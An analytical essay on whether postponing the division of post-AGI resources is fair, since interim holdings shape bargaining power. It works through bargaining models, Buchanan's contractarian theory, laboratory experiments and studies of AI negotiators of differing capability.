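# The circularity between resource holdings and bargaining power in post-AGI founding deliberation

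## The proposal to settle a few rules now and divide resources later

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, and "post-AGI" refers to the period after it exists. Writers disagree about how people should divide the wealth AGI would bring, and some propose postponing most of the decision. The parties would first adopt a minimal framework, a small set of rules to prevent war and irreversible mistakes, and leave everything else, including the distribution of resources, to later deliberation. The circularity objection is that the later deliberation cannot be neutral, because each party's bargaining power in it already depends on the resources that party holds.

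"Founding deliberation" here means the talks in which the parties settle the basic rules and initial resource shares of a post-AGI order. Nobody knows who would take part. States presumably would, and AI companies, people whose governments have little influence, or even AI systems might.

### What there would be to divide

The most immediate item is income from AI. A company that owns an AI system today keeps what the system earns. In *How to Make the Future Better*, a 2025 essay from the research group Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill predicts that developers will train AI systems not to ask for rights, so that the developers can go on owning them and collecting the proceeds of their labour. At the other extreme, AI systems would own themselves, sell their labour and vote, and they would soon be numerous enough to hold almost all the votes. A dispute about AI income therefore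 quickly becomes a dispute about who counts as a party to the deliberation.

AI systems run on chips, and chip factories are slow to build. MacAskill expects chips to become the bottleneck for further AI development. That would give Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan substantial bargaining power, because they make chips or essential equipment for producing them. There is more to gain from energy in the long run. The Sun emits about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, and a country or company that began to collect much of it could outgrow every rival without fighting any of them.

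Almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system and have no owner yet, and MacAskill admits that he has no good answer to who should get them. It is unclear whether every living person should receive an equal share, and what should go to future generations, digital people, or people who don't want to own a distant star. It is also unclear how much should be private property, how much people should govern in common, and how much they should leave alone as a nature reserve. He thinks it reasonably likely that no one will settle these questions, and that the rule in practice will be "seizers keepers", with the first country or company to grab the resources holding them indefinitely. In a podcast episode from November 2026, which Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter summarises, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of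 the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. If that is even roughly right, the United States or SpaceX would be the most likely to seize these resources first.

### Why some writers would wait

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes delay as a widely held view, but argues that some useful deals are possible only if the parties make them early. The case for delay usually starts from moral uncertainty. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill observes that utopias from Plato's *Republic* onwards look quite dystopian to modern readers, although their designers were confident in them. He sees no reason why today's designs should fare better with our descendants. Elsewhere he says that people currently lack the wisdom to know what the right decision would look like on what rights to give AI systems or how to use space.

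The second reason for waiting is that people may not be able to correct a mistake later, because the arrangement could be locked in, meaning that it becomes practically impossible to change. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) describes how AGI could bring this about. A dominant power, or a group of countries acting by treaty, could train an AGI to understand a constitution and aim to enforce it. They would then build police and military machines to obey that constitution and keep copies of the AGI in several places. From time to time they would reload the original to check that its successors had not drifted, and they could also consult it when they disagreed about a clause. Such a constitution, and any division of property written into it, could last indefinitely.

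Resources in space might stay with their first owners even without an enforcer. MacAskill thinks star systems will more likely than not be easier to defend than to conquer, since an attacker would have to cross many light-years in full view. In that case, the starting allocation would strongly shape the final one, whatever trading happened in between. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time, while a race would favour the most powerful. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), another Forethought paper, includes distributions of power, along with values and institutions, among the things that could become effectively permanent this century.

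MacAskill points out that a society can be locked in even when change is not impossible, because its rulers may be able to change it but never do so. He prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which a feature of society locks in when uncertainty about how it will finally turn out drops sharply. A society can therefore pass that point while everything still looks open to change, which matters for a plan meant to keep options open.

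The third reason is the hope that people will make better judgements later. They will know more about the world after AGI, and they may have AI systems to check facts, forecast consequences and find weak points in moral arguments. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey posted on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, lists three conditions for this: the benefit of what people learn by waiting must outweigh the harm from delay, the AI advisers must be safe to use during the transition, and the institutions that keep the options open must not themselves create a new lock-in.

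Another argument for temporary terms is that reluctant parties will sign them. MacAskill's example is Intelsat, the international body that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its founders started with interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join because they were provisional. Negotiations on definitive agreements began five years later, and those agreements came into force four years after that. The precedent is encouraging, but it concerns a single satellite network, whereas a post-AGI founding would leave open the ownership of most of the economy.

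### What the first rules would contain

No one has drafted a minimal framework in full. Most of the existing proposals are for rules against acting too soon. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests an explicit temporary ban on settling or acquiring resources in space, and clauses under which major treaties lapse unless the parties reauthorise them. Thomas Jefferson wanted all laws to expire in a similar way because he believed the earth belongs to the living, and he put the natural life of a constitution at 19 years. MacAskill would also consider rules that take effect only when a condition is met, such as the space economy reaching 1% of the size of the Earth's.

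Even a short list of rules has to bind people. In his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill called this the "lock-in paradox", meaning that people need to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. The economist Robin Hanson quotes the passage in his review *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* and argues that this remedy may cause the lock-in it is meant to prevent, because a central power strong enough to hold back competition among nations while everyone reflects would also be strong enough to fix its own values permanently. He complains that MacAskill does not consider that risk. MacAskill has since conceded a similar risk in *Better Futures*, where he allows that the whole world might at first commit itself only to some minimal moral norms, and that those norms might then lead inexorably to a far more thorough lock-in.

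A framework with few rules can still benefit some parties far more than others, in the distribution of resources as well as in values. A ban on claiming asteroids takes little from a country with no rockets and a great deal from a country with many, while a rule that leaves existing property alone favors those who already own the most.

### The long reflection and viatopia

One version of the proposal is the "long reflection", whose best-known statement is in the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020). Ord describes three phases, in a passage quoted in the forum post *what is existential security*. Humanity first reaches existential security, a condition in which the risk of extinction or a comparable catastrophe is low and stays low. It then holds the Long Reflection, and finally achieves its potential. In a passage quoted at the start of the essay *For A Deep Reflection*, Ord writes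 that humanity will by then have "room to breathe" and can take its time deciding which future it truly wants. In MacAskill's similar account in *What We Owe the Future*, people would spend many centuries in a stable and safe world, debating the nature of the good life, before they lock in values or spread across the stars.

In Ord's passage, "we" means humanity as a whole, and he doesn't discuss who owns what within it. The natural reading is that whatever division exists when the world becomes safe continues, except that everyone leaves the stars alone. MacAskill adds one limit, a norm or law to stop any single country from becoming too populous, which he compares to antitrust law. Leaving the division unaddressed matters more the longer the reflection lasts, because the interim division would be the only one that people alive during the reflection ever knew. Estimates collected in the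 EA Forum's *long reflection* entry run from centuries to millions of years, and few constitutions have lasted even as long as the shortest of these.

MacAskill coined the term "viatopia" for "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". The long reflection is one possible form of it. A society could aim for viatopia without knowing its final destination, just as lost travellers may know that they should climb to higher ground without knowing where they ought to end up. To describe such a state, MacAskill adapts John Rawls's notion of primary goods, the things a rational person wants whatever else they want, to societies. His provisional list includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, very low catastrophic risk, the ability to avoid war and the ability to reap gains from trade. He adds conditions for steering well, among them open options, deliberation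 in which better arguments win out over time, and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the arrangement.

Every item on that list describes a society as a whole. Two societies could be equally abundant, safe and good at trading even if a dozen people owned the data centres in one of them. Judging by his other essays, MacAskill would not be content with that. He argues there against letting any one country or company dominate, and wants a diversity of moral perspectives to retain power. So viatopia does assume that no single party holds enough to dictate to the rest. But the definition allows an enormous range of distributions between that minimum and equal shares. Critics have also attacked both ideas on other grounds. In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) call them "faint-heartedly liberal" and prefer to adapt existing markets and democracies.

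### Five terms, and a fishing boat

Marta owns a fishing boat, and Jonas knows where the fish are. On their own, Marta can rent the boat out for 100 euros a week and Jonas can earn 300 crewing for another skipper. If they fish together, they will clear 700.

Their *holdings* are what each controls when they sit down to talk. Marta has the boat, and Jonas has some savings and a standing offer of work. The *disagreement point*, or fallback, is what each gets if they fail to agree, here 100 euros a week for her and 300 for him. The *surplus* is what agreement produces beyond the sum of the fallbacks, here 700 minus 400, or 300. *Bargaining power* is the ability to move the agreement towards the terms one prefers. Jonas has a fair amount of it in May, since he can refuse any offer below 300 and lose nothing.

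Now suppose the season has already begun, so they agree to start fishing at once and fix their shares in October. Until then the money goes into Marta's account, since she owns the boat and somebody has to bank it, and Jonas draws a small allowance. By October Marta has saved a summer's takings, while Jonas has spent his savings and the other skipper has hired someone else. Together they still clear 700 a week, but Jonas's fallback has dropped from 300 to nothing. He may well accept 250, which he would have refused in May, even though Marta has not threatened or cheated him. If the harbour authority then issues permanent fishing licences only to that summer's boat owners, the result is *lock-in*, meaning that an arrangement they both thought of as temporary has become practically impossible to change.

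The founding after AGI has the same structure, with far more at stake. While the parties put off dividing the income, chips, energy and space, somebody still runs the data centres and collects the revenue, so a provisional division remains in force although no one agreed to it. When the parties later negotiate over whether to change that division, they bring whatever bargaining power it has given them, including the means to wait, walk out or make threats.

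## The circularity argument, and three ways holdings become bargaining power

The circularity objection has four premises:

1. The later division of resources is legitimate only if the deliberation that produces it is fair.
2. That deliberation is fair only if bargaining power does not decide its outcome.
3. A party's bargaining power in the deliberation depends on its holdings.
4. The parties' holdings at that point are the interim distribution, which the framework left open.

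If all four are true, a distribution that no one agreed to helps decide the one the parties agree to later, and the later one is not legitimate. How much this matters depends on how strongly holdings affect the outcome. Few people would call the talks unfair if holdings shifted the outcome by a thousandth, but if holdings determined nine tenths of it, postponing the division would do little more than delay approval of the existing one.

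Each of the main replies rejects one of the premises. The economist James Buchanan and the philosopher David Gauthier deny that bargaining power always makes a deliberation unfair. Buchanan would let people bargain from whatever they could keep in anarchy, and Gauthier from whatever they hold without having made others worse off. Rawls agrees that bargaining power must not decide the outcome, and separates it from holdings by having people choose principles without knowing what they hold. Advocates of an early agreement, made before anyone knows who will be ahead, also try to separate the two, as do defenders of equal standing, who hope rules of debate and voting can stop the wealthy from buying influence. Interim rules, such as a ban on claiming asteroids, address the fourth premise by keeping some of the disputed resources out of everyone's holdings until the parties have divided them.

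The first premise attracts less attention. Someone could reject it by saying that some division, such as an equal one, is just no matter who imposes it, but then there would be no reason to wait for a deliberation.

### The loop and the circle

The objection mixes a claim about causes with a claim about justification. The causal claim is that holdings shape the talks, and the talks then shape holdings. Marta's summer takings helped her get a better share in October, which would help her again the following year. The strength of this effect is an empirical question. It could vary between deliberations, and it need not grow from round to round.

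The justificatory circle would remain even if the loop were weak. To judge whether a deliberation was fair, one has to judge whether the parties entered it on fair terms, including what each of them held. But the framework put off the question of what anyone should hold, on the ground that only a fair deliberation could answer it. So nobody can establish that the procedure is fair without relying on a view about distribution that only a fair procedure could justify.

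Either problem can occur without the other. Suppose two countries hold the same amount of everything, so neither can force terms on the other, but one has ten times as many people. The loop does no harm here, but it is still unclear whether equality between countries was a fair place to start. Now suppose everyone already accepts that each living person should get an equal share. There is no circle, because people can judge both the talks and the result by that standard, but the richest parties could still use their wealth to bargain their way out of equal shares.

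Philosophers know the circle from contractarianism, the view that moral norms get their force from agreement among self-interested people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, the result of such an agreement may simply follow what Rawls called "threat advantage" unless theorists bring in prior moral norms to make the starting point fair. If they do, it is unclear what the agreement adds.

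A rough standard of fairness would partly avoid the circularity. People can agree that talks would be unfair if one company owned all the world's computing power, without agreeing on how much it should own. But any limit on holdings is already a decision about distribution, and someone has to put it into the minimal framework before the deliberation starts.

### Fallbacks and the surplus

Bargaining theory addresses whether holdings become bargaining power. Under the simplest rule for two parties, each gets its fallback plus half the surplus. Suppose A and B can produce 22 units together, and that without an agreement A gets 10 and B gets 2. The surplus is 22 − 12 = 10, so A gets 10 + 5 = 15 and B gets 2 + 5 = 7. Although neither can produce any of the surplus without the other, and they divide it equally, A still gets more than twice as much as B.

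The same rule can be written as:

A's payoff = (total + A's fallback − B's fallback) / 2

Only the difference between the fallbacks matters. One more unit in A's fallback gives A half a unit more in the agreement and B half a unit less. In the fishing example, under this rule Jonas would get 450 euros a week in May and 300 in October, after the other skipper had hired someone else.

The rule is a special case of a solution that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. Nash's solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over their fallbacks. With 22 units to share, gains of 5 and 5 give a product of 25, gains of 6 and 4 give 24, and gains of 7 and 3 give 21, so the solution is to split the surplus equally. The solution may not be an equal split when the parties cannot transfer benefits one for one.

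Nash derived the formula from a few conditions, which the game theorist Ken Binmore restates in *Social Contract II* (1988). Each party must do better than its fallback. The agreement must not depend on the scale used to measure anyone's preferences. If some possible agreements become unavailable but the one the parties would have chosen remains, they must still choose it. These three conditions allow one party's gain to count for more than the other's in the product. If the rule must also treat the parties symmetrically, their gains count equally.

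Binmore insists that the formula has no merit as an ethical ideal. It predicts what self-interested optimisers would agree to, and he thinks disliking the prediction is as pointless as disliking 2 + 2 = 4. The formula is therefore well suited to testing the third premise, which concerns how holdings affect an agreement, not whether the agreement is good.

### Who can afford to wait

Nash's conditions describe little of how people haggle. The economist Ariel Rubinstein modeled this process in 1982 as two parties taking turns making offers until one accepts. Both would rather have their share sooner, so at each turn the proposer offers just enough that the other gains nothing by refusing and making a counter-offer. That amount is smaller when the other party strongly dislikes waiting.

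When the pause between offers becomes very short, the advantage of going first disappears and the result approaches Nash's solution, with each party's gain weighted by its patience. If B discounts the future at twice A's rate, A gets two thirds of the surplus, and the division changes from 15 and 7 to about 16.7 and 5.3. Impatience is a fixed input in Rubinstein's model, but in real negotiations it often depends on holdings. Jonas might settle for 250 in October, less than the 300 he would get from an equal split, because he has spent his savings and cannot wait through a long argument.

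The model also helps identify what counts as a fallback. Binmore distinguishes the impasse point, which is what the parties receive while still negotiating, from what they would receive after breaking off for good. He argues that Nash's formula should use the impasse point as the fallback unless a party can irrevocably commit to leaving.

If a founding leaves the division open, the impasse point is the interim distribution. While the talks continue, the party that collects the AI revenue has a high fallback and no reason to hurry. The third and fourth premises are therefore more closely connected than they look.

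Some interim arrangements are therefore more neutral than others. Suppose A and B begin with fallbacks of 10 and 2. If an interim arrangement raises A's fallback to 14 while they talk, the eventual division moves from 15 and 7 to 17 and 5. If it instead raises each fallback by 2, the division stays at 15 and 7. Binmore reaches the general version of this result by considering managers and workers who give up old privileges step by step and can demand a new negotiation at any point. They keep to the original deal only if every step moves both sides proportionately towards it. An interim economy in which one party collects nearly all the gains is far from meeting this condition.

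### Leaving the table

Whether an alternative strengthens a party depends on when that party can use it. If Jonas can take his crewing work by the week while he and Marta argue, the 300 euros it pays are part of his fallback and raise his share to 450. If the other skipper insists on a contract for the whole season, the offer is an outside option, which Jonas can take only by leaving the talks. If neither he nor Marta earns anything while they argue, they would split the 700 equally, and threatening to leave for 300 would gain Jonas nothing because he would already get 350.

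The 22-unit example works the same way. A is due 15. An outside option worth 12 changes nothing, because B knows A would be foolish to take it. An outside option worth 17 does bind. B has to offer 17, but no more, to keep A from leaving, which leaves B with 5. Economists who put the outside option into the formula as if it were a fallback would instead predict 16 for A in the first case and 18.5 in the second.

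*An Outside Option Experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested these two ways of predicting a deal. The first treats the outside option as the fallback and splits what remains. The second assumes that bargainers act strategically, which implies that the option is irrelevant unless someone would actually leave to take it. The strategic prediction performed well in comparison.

This result limits the circularity objection. A country gains nothing in the talks from having a mediocre alternative to a global agreement, such as a small alliance of its own, if the agreement already offers it more. Outside options most help parties that could nearly do without everyone else. After AGI, those might be the countries or companies that own enough chips, energy and robots to run an economy alone.

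### Withholding labour

Even workers who own little have long had bargaining power, because they can stop working. Suppose a firm and its workforce together produce 100 a day, and neither side gets anything during a strike. Both fallbacks are then zero, so the rule gives each side 50.

Now suppose the firm buys AI systems that can keep part of the business running during a strike, bringing in 40 a day. The firm's fallback is now 40, the surplus falls to 60, and the firm gets 70 while the workers get 30. When the systems can bring in 80, the workers get 10. When they can bring in the full 100, no surplus is left to share, and a strike costs the firm nothing. Wages fall at each stage even if the firm never replaces anyone, because the systems raise what the firm would earn during a strike.

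The timing of the alternative matters here too. If the firm could use AI only after dismissing everyone and rebuilding its operations, the AI would be an outside option. If it were worth 40 to the firm, it would change nothing, and if it were worth 80, it would leave the workers with 20. AI that can take over on the first morning of a strike is therefore worse for the workers than equally capable AI that takes a year to install.

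Office workers would lose most of this leverage first, because their work is cognitive. Electricians and nurses would keep more of theirs until robots could do their jobs. People might also retain votes, savings and the ability to disrupt things, and a public income they could draw during a dispute would improve their fallback. But the power to withhold labour is greatest before the machines arrive, so postponing the division until afterwards hurts people who live on wages more than people who own the machines.

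### Threats, and two musicians

A threat raises a party's share by making failure worse for the other side. Suppose A can do something that would leave itself 1 unit worse off and B 2 units worse off if the talks collapsed. The fallbacks become 9 and 0, the surplus rises to 13, and the division is 15.5 to A and 6.5 to B. A gains half a unit without carrying out the threat, and nobody has produced anything new. If the losses were instead 2 for A and 1 for B, the threat would backfire, leaving A with 14.5.

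The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite made the point with two musicians in a lecture that he published as *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (1955). Luke, a classical pianist, and Matthew, a jazz trumpeter, are neighbours who can hear each other play. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* gives their preferences on scales from 0 to 1:

| | Matthew is silent | Matthew plays |
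|---|---|---|
| **Luke is silent** | Luke 1/6, Matthew 0 | Luke 1/2, Matthew 1 |
| **Luke plays** | Luke 1, Matthew 2/9 | Luke 0, Matthew 1/9 |

Luke and Matthew would each most like to play alone. If they cannot agree on a schedule, both play at once. That is the worst outcome for Luke, but Matthew would dislike complete silence even more. Matthew therefore has a threat advantage, because he can tolerate the noise better than Luke can.

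Nash's solution gives Luke one evening in 14 and Matthew the other 13, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics*. A rule that equalises their gains on these scales gives Luke 7 evenings in 23. Gauthier's rule, which compares each man's gain with the most he could have gained, gives Luke 4 in 11. Braithwaite himself used a different way of comparing the two men's gains and recommended 17 evenings for Luke to every 26 for Matthew. Matthew gets more evenings than Luke under all four rules, so his advantage does not depend on choosing Nash's.

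Luke's share depends a good deal on what happens when the men disagree. Suppose the landlord enforces silence until they settle on a schedule. Their tastes, instruments and possible schedules are unchanged, but the fallback is now worth 1/6 to Luke and 0 to Matthew. Nash's solution then gives Luke 13 evenings in 42 instead of 3 in 42. Matthew still gets more than two thirds of the evenings, mainly because Luke minds listening to Matthew less than Matthew minds listening to Luke. Threat advantage therefore accounts for much, but not all, of the original gap.

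Neither musician owns more than the other, and Matthew's advantage comes from his tastes. In a dispute between countries, the ability to put up with conflict would depend much more on holdings. A country with missile defences and data centres spread over several continents would lose less in a war than a country whose only data centre is next to its capital. The first country might therefore get better terms without ever mentioning war.

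Many threats are not believable, because carrying them out would hurt the party that made them. If the talks collapsed, A would have to give up 1 unit to carry out its threat and would gain only revenge. Binmore therefore insists that a theory of bargaining must explain why anyone would believe a threat, and that a commitment needs some mechanism to enforce it. Such mechanisms may be easier to build after AGI. An AI that could reliably enforce a constitution, as in MacAskill's account of lock-in, could presumably also carry out a threat that its owner would later prefer to drop.

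Social contract theorists usually forbid force and fraud when parties make the agreement. This rule would exclude A's threat but leave the original fallbacks of 10 and 2 unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the fine line between coercing someone with violence and persuading them to accept bad terms because the alternative is penury. A ban on threats is worth having, but it doesn't remove the bargaining power a party has because it needs the agreement less.

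### What people do in the laboratory

Real people exploit their bargaining advantages less than theory predicts. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm*, found this even among subjects who had earned their fallbacks rather than being assigned them. In about a quarter of cases, one person's fallback was worth more than half of the total, so an equal split would have left that person worse off than no deal.

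Zwick and Mak, in *Gaming with Fairness*, reviewed experiments in which people take turns making offers, and found that settlements usually fall between the theoretical prediction and an equal split. But the results depend heavily on the details, as two 1990 experiments on the cost of delay show. In one, Weg and colleagues had pairs bargain over 60 Israeli shekels, which lost value with each round of delay and lost it faster for one person than for the other. Theory predicted that a patient person who moved first would get 91% of the money when the other was much less patient. The subjects did not divide the money this way, and a model based on equal payoffs fitted the results well.

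In the other experiment, Rapoport and colleagues charged each person a fixed fee for every round instead. When one paid 0.1 shekels a round and the other 2.5, in theory the person with the lower fee should get all 30 shekels if they moved first. With some experience, the subjects came close to this extreme split. Presumably they could see who was paying more to keep bargaining. Founding talks might resemble this experiment, since a poor country would have bills to pay for as long as the talks lasted and a rich one would hardly notice the cost.

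A later experiment, by Weg and Zwick in 1994, added the right to quit. Pairs bargained over $20, and delay cost one person $2 a round and the other 10 cents. In some games either person could quit, which left both with none of the $20. In theory this right makes no difference, because quitting pays nothing. When the person with the lower cost moved first and had already done so twice before, that person took at least 80% of the money in 59% of the games without a right to quit, but in none of the games with one. The people with the higher cost quit in only 4 of 108 games.

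A party with a bad alternative may do better than theory predicts if it can refuse openly and the others dislike being refused. This complicates the finding of Binmore and colleagues that an option nobody would take has no effect. People who have no way to refuse, because others negotiate for them or because the agreement will bind them whether they sign or not, lose this advantage.

Fairness may restrain the parties less in a real founding than in the experiments, which involve small sums and subjects who often know little about the game when they begin. Binmore has long argued that people start with an equal split because it is familiar, and abandon it once they understand their strategic position and have enough at stake. Governments and companies negotiating over the solar system would have plenty at stake and advisers to explain their position. But they would also have publics that could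 reject an insulting offer.

### Voice: drafts, experts and invitations

Holdings also affect who gets to speak and what the parties discuss. If A controls the agenda and can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, a purely rational B will accept anything above its fallback of 2, and A keeps almost 20 of the 22 units instead of 15. In the experiments that Zwick and Mak describe, however, people making such offers gave away much more than they had to, and recipients often rejected offers of less than half. Still, a party that can write the only draft and decide when to hold the vote has an advantage, even if the others wouldn't let it take everything.

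Expertise matters because parties can bargain only over what they know about. Suppose B wrongly believes that agreement would produce 18 units rather than 22. B would then think 5 a fair half-share settlement, and A could keep 17. Valuing a data centre is hard, and very few organisations could say what the right to mine a particular asteroid would be worth in fifty years. Most of these organisations already build rockets or have the computing power to model a space economy.

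Holdings also give a party more access to the negotiations. A small delegation cannot sit in ten working groups at once, and a party that meets the chair every week will hear about a compromise before a party that flies in for the final session. Money also buys some political influence in existing democracies, though how much is disputed.

The most important question is who gets invited. In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, including a promise to have their own staff and outside experts test new systems before release. Together, these seven companies built leading AI models and ran much of the world's cloud computing.

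A list like that makes sense because a promise to test AI systems before release is worth little unless the companies that build them make it. The commitments dealt with safety, security and trust, and did not divide up any resources. But far more people depend on what these companies do than run them, and none of the seven needed anyone's vote to take part. If the organisers of a founding deliberation chose participants the same way, they would invite whoever could wreck the agreement and might see no need to invite anybody else.

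Contractarian theories have a similar weakness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they require the parties to be able to contribute to cooperation, or at least to threaten to disrupt it. Critics object that this excludes severely disabled people, the global poor and animals. If AI took over most paid work, a large part of humanity could be excluded too, unless they had secured a place in the talks on some other ground.

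### Negotiators of unequal strength

AI systems may do much of the negotiating, and some parties will have better systems than others. The best evidence so far on how such negotiations turn out comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a market in second-hand goods. Anthropic recruited 69 of its employees and gave each a budget of $100. Its AI model Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and AI agents then did all the bargaining without consulting the employees again.

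The researchers ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants did not know which model represented them or which run would determine the real exchange of goods.

People with the stronger model did better. In the mixed runs they completed about two more deals each. Across all four runs, on average, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20. The same buyer paid $38 for a broken folding bicycle when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect, so participants could not make up for a weaker model with tougher instructions.

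The people who lost out didn't notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. This was a pilot study among colleagues, who had little reason to be ruthless, but it is still evidence against treating the parties' satisfaction as proof that a negotiation was fair.

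Other experiments found similar gaps. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) simulated consumer markets and found that larger versions of Qwen, a family of Chinese models, got better deals than smaller ones as buyers and as sellers. The seller's model made more difference than the buyer's. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which studied supply contracts between firms, more capable models realised more of the available surplus and were better at avoiding contracts that left their own side worse off than no contract. A party's fallback may therefore fail to protect it if its negotiator is weak, because the negotiator may sign something worse.

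Not every kind of skill gives this advantage. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues told AI negotiators what the other side wanted (*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, 2026). The agents understood this and used it in their reasoning, but did not reliably get better results. They often made concessions on what the other side valued without getting anything they valued in return, and the final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers. Current agents may thus fail to exploit a strong position for much the same reason inexperienced people do. There is little reason to expect this to last, and in the meantime whoever makes the opening offer has an advantage.

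Better AI could also help weak parties. A poor country that could never afford a hundred trade lawyers might be able to afford a hundred AI ones. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites early evidence that less capable agents lose predictably to stronger ones, but argues that agents could also greatly reduce online platforms' power over their users. Whether AI narrows or widens the gap in founding talks will depend on how much better the best systems are than the widely available ones. A company that kept its strongest model for itself could have better advice than any government it was negotiating with.

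The same paper discusses two remedies that others have suggested, guaranteeing everyone a baseline service and certifying agents so that they deal only with agents of similar ability. Matching agents by ability might work in a market with thousands of traders, but in founding talks a small country cannot bargain only with its equals. A baseline service would work if it gave every party a negotiator close to the best available. But the owners of the best models and the chips to run them would then have to share both before the talks began, which would already redistribute holdings.

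## Buchanan: bargaining from what each party could hold in anarchy

Buchanan agrees that the terms of a founding agreement depend on how powerful the parties are, but he does not think this makes it defective. In *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), he asks what rules self-interested people would accept if they began with no law, without assuming that they begin as equals. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), he and Gordon Tullock had treated people as roughly equal by supposing that they chose rules while unsure of their own future positions. By 1975 he thought that a theory of law based on equality was too easy to refute, and that it would be more useful to show that even very unequal people would agree to some kind of law.

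### The natural distribution

The book's fourth chapter, *Constitutional Contract*, begins with two people, A and B, who share an island and live on bananas. Nobody owns anything. They may differ in their tastes, their abilities, and how fertile their part of the island is. At first they leave each other alone. A gets ten bananas from six units of effort, and B gets twelve from five.

This peace cannot last, because people can store bananas and so can steal them. Each would gain by raiding the other's store if the other did not respond, but the other hides the bananas, stands guard and raids back. Both adjust until neither can do better by changing how much effort they put into producing, guarding and stealing. Buchanan calls the resulting holdings the *natural distribution*, a term he takes from the economist Winston Bush. These holdings may be very different from what each person produced,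 since someone who is bad at farming can be very good at stealing.

No one agrees to the natural distribution, and Buchanan thinks no one could, because until the struggle settles down people do not know what they would be giving up in a contract. Once it has settled, each can predict fairly well what they will have, and they can start to bargain. In bargaining theory terms, the natural distribution is the disagreement point for the first contract. Buchanan avoids the justificatory circle because he can find this starting point by working out what each party could keep, without deciding what anyone ought to hold.

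### Laying down arms

Anarchy is expensive. In one common model of it, which Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006) review in *Economics of Conflict*, the parties divide their effort between arms and production, and everything they produce is up for grabs. Each party's expected share depends on its arms:

A's share = (A's arms)^m / [(A's arms)^m + (B's arms)^m]

The number m measures how decisive fighting is. When m is 1, a party with 60% of the arms can expect 60% of the goods. When m is higher, the better-armed side wins more reliably. Suppose m is 1, A and B each have 12 units of effort, and each unit of effort can make one unit of goods. Each party will spend 6 units on arms, so together they produce 12 units of goods instead of 24, and each gets 6 instead of 12.

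Both would gain from a *disarmament contract*, in which each agrees to guard and raid less because the other will do the same. Neither has to admit that the other rightfully owns the bananas he holds. They might go further and agree to stop all raiding, so that each keeps what he produces. Buchanan expects many people to settle on this rule because it is simple and obvious, but he gives it no special moral standing. John Locke thought people had a natural right to what they produced, whereas Buchanan treats the rule as one possible bargain among many.

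Two people can enforce their own agreement, since each knows that cheating would send them both back to anarchy. In a community of a hundred, one theft barely affects how everyone else behaves, so everyone is tempted to steal. The members therefore need an enforcer, which Buchanan compares to a referee whom two boys appoint for a game of marbles. The referee enforces the rules but does not decide how many marbles each boy starts with. Buchanan admits there is no obvious way to restrain the enforcer.

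### Paying B to stop stealing

An offer to disarm is sometimes not enough to win agreement. Suppose A has 20 units of effort and B has only 4, with m still at 1. B does best to spend all 4 on arms, and A spends about 5.8. A ends up with 8.4 units of goods and B with 5.8. If A proposes that both disarm and each keep what he produces, B will refuse, because he would get only 4.

A can solve this by giving B something first. If A gives B 3 units, A keeps 17 and B has 7, and both do better than in anarchy. Buchanan concludes that some redistribution may have to come before anyone can have secure property. He adds that instead of giving B a lump sum, A might accept a clause that pays for public goods through progressive taxes, which would be worth more to B than to A.

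This part of the theory is more egalitarian than Buchanan's reputation suggests, but B receives the transfer because B is dangerous. Someone just as poor but too weak to raid anyone has nothing to offer in exchange for one.

The terms can be much worse when one person is far stronger. Buchanan writes that the strong may then let the weak produce and seize nearly everything. Their disarmament contract would resemble a contract of slavery, in which the weak agree to work for the strong in return for a little more than bare subsistence, and the strong no longer have to take goods by force. Buchanan concedes that this is a "somewhat tortuous interpretation of slavery", but he includes it because he wants the theory to cover every case.

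### From 15 and 7 to 13 and 9

In the fifth chapter, *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, Buchanan explains why people might respect the existing division even though no living person signed a founding contract. He says they compare what they have with what they could expect if everyone renegotiated the contract today. He calls the range of results they could reasonably expect their *renegotiation expectations*. People whose positions fall within that range are more likely to obey the rules, and those well below it are more likely to break them.

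The 22-unit example in the discussion of fallbacks uses Buchanan's figures. A and B get 10 and 2 in anarchy, and 15 and 7 under the contract. Years later their relative strength has changed, and A believes that anarchy would leave them with 6 each. On that estimate, B would lose only 1 unit if the contract broke down, rather than 5, so the division of 15 and 7 has become fragile. A may therefore offer to move to 13 and 9, giving up 2 units to make the remaining 13 safer.

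Buchanan does not derive the 13 and 9 from a formula. If the two split the surplus equally from the new fallbacks, each would get 11. B might still accept 9, because getting 11 could require a period of anarchy. B might even accept 7, if B would lose more in the fighting than the 4 units it hoped to gain.

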